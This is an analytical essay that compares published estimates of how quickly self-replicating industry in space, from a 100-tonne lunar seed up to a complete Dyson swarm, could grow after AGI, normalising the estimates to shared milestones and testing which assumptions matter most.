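Before anyone builds a factory in space, companies could measure how many human hours an automated factory on Earth needs to make each tonne of equipment. In Clancy's model, once people are the scarce input, output can double only when the hours per tonne halve or the workforce doubles. If the hours per tonne halved every year, the tasks still done by people would barely slow an economy that doubled yearly. If the hours stopped falling at a twentieth of their original level, Binder's 20-fold expansion would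 be close to the limit.

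## The estimates compared on the same start and end points

Armstrong and Sandberg's plan takes about 36 years to surround the Sun with solar collectors, while Metzger and colleagues allow about 20 years for a self-sufficient industry on the Moon. The growth rates behind the two estimates are almost identical, although the finished collectors would capture about ten billion billion times as much power as the lunar industry uses. Most of the published estimates need to be adjusted for differences like these before anyone can tell whether they disagree.

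### Milestones in order of size

The published estimates end at events that differ in size by up to 20 orders of magnitude. The last column below shows the number of doublings in power from NASA's 100-tonne lunar seed to each end point.

| Milestone | Power | Mass | Doublings from the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First factory that makes most of its own parts | 1.7 megawatts | 100 tonnes | 0 |
| Space economy worth 1% of Earth's | 200 gigawatts | 12 million tonnes | 17 |
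| Off-world energy use equal to humanity's today | 20 terawatts | 1.2 billion tonnes | 23.5 |
| 0.1% of a Dyson swarm | 4×10²³ watts | 2×10¹⁴ tonnes of foil | 58 |
| Complete Dyson swarm | 4×10²⁶ watts | 2×10¹⁷ tonnes of foil | 68 |

Metzger and colleagues support the size in the first row. In their slower case, the equipment on the Moon stays near 100 tonnes for several generations and grows quickly only once it can make all its own parts. They think the match between this mass and NASA's figure may be significant.

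The masses in the second and third rows assume NASA's ratio of 17 kilowatts per tonne of factory. *The AI industrial explosion part 4* lists materials for Binder's lightweight solar grid on Earth, which allows a rough check. Supplying 18 terawatts would take about 590 million tonnes of nine elements, mostly iron. The list leaves out aluminium and several other materials, so a total of about a billion tonnes seems reasonable.

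Foil captures far more power per tonne than a factory uses, so the last two rows depend on whether doublings are counted by power or by mass. A complete foil swarm is 68 doublings from the seed by power and 51 by mass. The conversions below use power.

In a Forethought essay, MacAskill suggested the 1% milestone as the trigger for limits on claiming resources in space. The table assumes that a space economy worth 1% of Earth's would use 1% as much energy as humanity does now. That stops being true if Earth's economy grows too. If industry on Earth expanded 500-fold, to roughly the limit set by waste heat, 1% of its energy use would be 100 terawatts, five times what humanity uses now, and the trigger would come nine doublings later than in the table. If both economies doubled every year, the space economy's share would not rise until growth on Earth slowed.

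Imports from Earth could also set off the trigger early. Fortune (2026) reports Elon Musk's prediction in February that within five years, the AI launched into space each year would equal all the AI on Earth. He argued that utilities can't build power plants fast enough for AI, and that solar panels for space cost less because they need less glass and weatherproofing. If AI on Earth used 50 gigawatts, about as much as all the world's data centres used in 2024, four years of launches at that level would put 200 gigawatts of Earth-made hardware in orbit. A rule based on energy use would then apply before anyone had built a factory in space.

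MacAskill also mentions a much earlier trigger, the start of an intelligence explosion. Most of the interval being estimated falls between his two triggers.

### Being able to build something and having built it

Some of the shortest estimates, including Cotra's year or two and Christiano's weeks or months, cover only the time until AI has invented something or could build it, which can be long before it is built.

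Cotra draws this distinction in Planned Obsolescence. If AI could run power plants and chip factories without people, but people still did the work, the AI population would not yet be self-sufficient. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. AI companies already automate as much of their own research as they can, and they could buy or build the parts of the supply chain that lag behind.

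Her argument is weaker for space because the AI industry already has factories that AI could take over, whereas a lunar industry would have to build its own. Even after AI can design a complete swarm, 68 doublings remain.

### Starting points in order

The earliest starting point in these estimates is the automation of AI research. AGI as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* defines it, which covers non-physical tasks, comes at about the same time or later. Next, AI could direct human workers. Forethought puts this stage before robot factories because directing workers requires only better cognitive abilities. Robots that can do every physical job come later still, and building enough of them to replace human workers takes more time. Superintelligence could arrive before or after capable robots.

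Forethought expects physical work to be automated after cognitive work because physical work is more varied and its training data costs more to collect. Making millions of robots would also take years, even with a perfect design, whereas a company that has trained a powerful AI can run millions of copies at once.

Estimates of the time from AGI to fully automated physical labour differ by more than a decade. Binder expects tens of millions of robots within a few years. In their *Asterisk* debate, Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people an AI-run industry would still need before full automation. Cotra suggests that a few thousand people might be enough to help millions of robots. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions of people, because mines, telephone poles and crawl spaces are spread all over the world and each needs somebody nearby for the 1% of work that robots can't do.

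An industry concentrated around one lunar base would avoid some of that problem. But it would have almost nobody nearby to help, so a space industry needs nearly full automation earlier than industry on Earth does.

### The main estimates side by side

"Stated" means that the source gives the interval. "Derived" means that the interval follows from dates or growth rates in the source.

| Source and year | Start | Milestone | Interval | Doubling time | Closure assumed | Stated or derived |
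|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982 | Seed lands on the Moon | Output of 4 billion tonnes a year | 36 years | 1.4 years | Nearly full | Stated, as 18 working years |
| Metzger and colleagues, 2013 | First landing on the Moon | Self-sufficient lunar industry | About 20 years | About 1 year | Rises to full | Stated |
| Metzger and colleagues, 2013 | First landing on the Moon | A million times US energy use | 33 years | 7.6 months after year 10 | Full | Derived |
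| Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013 | Solar panels working on Mercury | Complete swarm | 36 years | 7 to 8 months | Full | Derived from a stated 31 years of mining |
| Stone | Construction begins | Complete swarm | 20 to 60 years | 7 to 8 months at first | Not given | Stated |
| Christiano, 2023 | AI can do all human cognitive work | Ability to build a Dyson sphere | Weeks or months | Not given | Not given | Stated |
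| Cotra, quoted by Epoch AI, 2026 | Many superhuman AIs | Invention of nanotechnology or near-light-speed craft | 1 to 2 years | Not given | Not given | Stated |
| Kokotajlo, 2023 | AI can do 99% of remote jobs | 1,000 times the energy use of 2023 | 4 years | 5 months | Not given | Derived |
| Erdil, 2023 | AI can do 99% of remote jobs | 1,000 times the energy use of 2023 | 114 years | 11 years | Not given | Derived |
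| Shulman, 2024 | Robots that double every month | Robots on the Moon and all the asteroids | About 1 year | 1 month | Not given | Stated |
| AI 2027, 2025 | Superintelligence | Trillions of tons of satellites around the Sun | About 7 years | About 8 months on Earth | Not given | Derived |
| Binder, 2026 | Full automation | Industry reaches Earth's heat limit | 13 to 20 years | About 1 year; 1 to 2 for later doublings of electricity | Whole economy | Derived |
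| Musk in Fortune, 2026 | Today | Yearly launches of AI equal all AI on Earth | 5 years | Not given | None | Stated |
| Metaculus question by will_aldred, 2024 | AGI | Swarm under construction | 0.3% chance within 5 years | Not given | Not given | Stated |
| Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026 | Today | The Sun's whole output | 200 to 3,000 years | 5 to 70 years | Not relevant | Stated |

Only Shulman gives an interval from an AI starting point to machines working across the solar system. That interval begins when the number of robots is already doubling every month. The engineering studies describe growth in space in far more detail, but their timelines begin when equipment arrives there.

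### Converting them

This comparison starts each estimate at AGI and ends it when off-world energy use equals humanity's current use, about 23.5 doublings from a 100-tonne seed. It assigns every estimate the same ten-year start-up delay, with five years to make capable robots in large numbers and five to develop, test and land the first seed. No source gives the ten-year figure. The comparison uses it only so that differences in start-up delay don't hide other differences between the estimates.

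In Metzger and colleagues' plan, industry uses 10¹⁵ joules a year by the tenth year after the first landing. Humanity uses about 6.3×10²⁰, which is 630,000 times as much. At a tripling every year, closing the gap takes

ln(630,000) / ln(3) ≈ 12 years

so the growth phase lasts 22 years, and the total from AGI is 32.

Armstrong and Sandberg start with a square kilometre of panels that supplies about 3 gigawatts, nearly 1,800 times as much as NASA's seed. Starting from NASA's seed instead adds about 11 doublings, for a total of 23.5. At seven to eight months each, they take 14 to 16 years.

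Stone's estimate of 20 to 60 years covers the whole swarm. If construction starts from one 100-tonne seed and the doubling time stays constant, the first 23.5 of the 68 doublings take 35% of that time, or 7 to 21 years.

| Estimate | Working | Growth phase | From AGI, with a ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman | 23.5 × 1 month | 2 years | 12 years |
| AI 2027, starting from one seed | 23.5 × 8 weeks | 4 years | 14 years |
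| Stone | 35% of 20 to 60 years | 7 to 21 years | 17 to 31 years |
| Armstrong and Sandberg | 23.5 × 7 to 8 months | 14 to 16 years | 24 to 26 years |
| Metzger and colleagues | 10 years + 12 years | 22 years | 32 years |
| Binder's rate for Earth, applied to space | 23.5 × 1 year | 24 years | 34 years |
| Freitas and Gilbreath | 1 year of setting up + 23.5 × 1.4 years | 34 years | 44 years |

All these totals are derived, and Binder did not apply his rate to space. The eight weeks for AI 2027 is how long its satellites would take if they grew from a single 100-ton shipment. If the robot economy on Earth instead sent billions of tons by 2030, it would pass this milestone almost at once.

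The totals are within a factor of four of each other, partly because they all include the same ten-year delay. The growth phases alone differ by a factor of 17. If the AI 2027 scenario's own delay of two to three years is used instead, its total falls from 14 years to about six.

Much of the apparent disagreement between the engineering estimates disappears when they are converted to the same start and end points. Metzger and colleagues' industry would match the Sun's output about 50 years after the first landing if it kept tripling. Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm would take about 43 years if it started from a 100-tonne seed. The seven-year difference comes mainly from the slow first decade on the Moon in Metzger and colleagues' plan. In both plans, the industry later doubles every seven to eight months. This match is not independent confirmation, because Metzger and colleagues assumed their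 rate, and Armstrong and Sandberg calculated theirs from an assumed five-year delay.

### How much the milestone matters

Moving the end point from 1% of Earth's economy to a complete swarm adds 51 doublings. That is 51 years if each takes a year, but less than two years if each takes two weeks. The last ten doublings are the thousandfold increase from 0.1% of a swarm to all of it, which takes ten years at the slower rate and about five months at the faster one.

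The choice of milestone therefore makes little difference to the estimated time if doublings take two weeks, provided that heat, travel and materials don't slow the later ones. It matters much more if doublings take a year, so forecasters who expect that need to specify which milestone they mean.

The size of the first shipment has a similar effect. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a mature self-copying machine could weigh 30 grams, with 500 tonnes as a cautious upper limit. The upper limit comes from a probe design by Freitas that would take 500 years to copy itself, largely because it collects fuel so slowly. If doubling takes a year, starting with 30 grams instead of 100 tonnes adds about 22 years, while starting with 500 tonnes saves just over two years. Starting with a million tonnes would save 13 years, which might be worth the launch costs to a rich automated economy on Earth.

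### Which assumptions change the answer most

The middle case assumes a ten-year delay, one-year doublings, full closure and a milestone of humanity's present energy use. It takes 34 years. The fast case differs only in that machines double every two weeks, and it takes 11 years. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Middle case, normally 34 years | Fast case, normally 11 years |
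|---|---|---|
| Closure of 99.9%, with 10,000 tonnes of imports a year | 143 years | 128 years |
| Milestone: from 1% of Earth's economy to a complete swarm | 27 to 78 years | 10.6 to 12.6 years |
| Doubling time: from 16 days to 2 years | 11 to 57 years | Already fast |
| Start-up delay: from 2 to 30 years | 26 to 54 years | 3 to 31 years |

Closure has the largest effect in both cases, but only if the number of landings stays fixed. With 99.9% closure, the middle case reaches its import limit after about 17 years of growth and then takes another 116 years to reach 1.2 billion tonnes. A hundred times as many landings, or about 27 a day with 100 tonnes each, would remove the limit from the middle case and nearly remove it from the fast one. The disagreement is therefore about closure and rocket capacity together, since importing the remaining 0.1% would be a serious problem for a space agency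 but perhaps a minor one for a fully automated Earth.

The milestone ranks second in the middle case, just ahead of the doubling time, but that order depends on the ranges used. Sixteen days is Binder's limit for energy production alone, and two years is about what NASA's factory would take without cooperation between machines. Binder also estimates that an automated economy on Earth would double every 20 months if it reinvested only half its output. A space industry growing at that rate would reach the milestone 49 years after AGI.

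Overcoming Bias' *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* gives a much slower rate for today's economy, a doubling every 15 years. If space industry grew no faster than that, the total would be about 360 years, and the doubling time would have the largest effect on it. But this rate comes from an economy that needs human workers. The essay also describes how doubling times fell from a quarter of a million years among foragers to about a thousand years under farming, and then to 15 years. Each transition took less time than the previous economy took to double. If that held again, the move to faster growth would take less than 15 years, though two or three transitions are very little evidence.

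The start-up delay ranks last in the middle case and second in the fast case. A two-year delay is roughly the gap in AI 2027 between superintelligence and robots leaving Earth. A 30-year delay combines Lee's upper estimate of 20 years for mass-producing good robots with another ten for adapting them to space. Part of any near-term delay depends on SpaceX's Starship. Forethought's study of orbital data centres found that it was the only rocket on track to provide cheap and frequent enough launches, with competitors years behind. If superintelligence arrived decades from now, more launchers would probably be available.

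### Disagreements that disappear

Metaculus's 0.3% forecast conflicts with very few of the other estimates. With a ten-year delay, no estimate in the conversion table would have a swarm started by five years after AGI, however fast the machines could double later. The forecast conflicts with AI 2027, in which robots move into space two to three years after superintelligence.

Cotra's estimate of a year or two is also compatible with Metzger and colleagues' estimate of decades, because an AI civilisation could invent nanotechnology in its second year and still spend many more years building an industry with it. If the nanotechnology worked well, it would shorten the industry's doubling time, and building the industry would take less time than Metzger and colleagues estimate.

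The extrapolations that give centuries or millennia don't contradict the shorter estimates either, because they leave out full automation. Someone could accept both Nachtrieb and Smith's estimate of 1,000 years at 3% growth and the estimate of 34 years after AGI.

Much of the gap between Kokotajlo and Erdil may also have closed, since by 2025 Erdil expected the economy to eventually double every year or two. At that rate, the growth phase lasts 24 to 47 years. The two would then disagree mostly about when AGI arrives and how long it takes to automate everything else.

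### Disagreements that remain

Shulman and the AI 2027 team expect industry to double within weeks or months, while Binder's data support a doubling time of about a year with existing methods. This difference remains whatever the start point or milestone, and it changes the estimated time to the common milestone by about 20 years.

Some of the difference between the estimates may arise because they answer different questions about growth. A comment on *AI industrial takeoff part 1*, the first post in Binder's series, distinguishes how fast today's machines could multiply from how fast machines chosen for rapid growth could multiply with today's technology. Binder calculates the second rate, which suits a seed factory because engineers can design it with the right mix of machines from the start. The first rate matters for the rockets, robots and chips that Earth has to supply in the early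 years, and in that case Binder expects electricity to take about four years to double. Neither rate includes the effect of new technology, which accounts for most of the speed that Shulman and the AI 2027 team expect.

Cotra and Lee also still disagree on the same start and end points, because both use the same definition of self-sufficient AI and count from the same year. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee gives it less than a 10% chance in the next 20 years and a 10% to 20% chance of never happening. Cotra expects a period in which nobody can be sure whether the few people still involved are replaceable, so it may be hard to agree afterwards on when AI became self-sufficient.

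Cotra and Lee come closest to a testable disagreement when Cotra asks Lee to imagine that everyone accepts robots' bodies as good enough and that production doubles every year. Lee agrees that the manufacturing trend would then be very predictable, but he doesn't think the same is true of repairs.

Growth in space could depend heavily on how many broken machines can be repaired. A stock of machines that would double every year without breakdowns would take about 23 months to double if a third of the machines failed beyond repair each year. The middle case would then take 55 years instead of 34. If two-thirds failed each year, a single doubling would take about 26 years. None of the fast estimates includes a failure rate for machines off Earth, and nobody has run a factory off Earth that could provide data for one.
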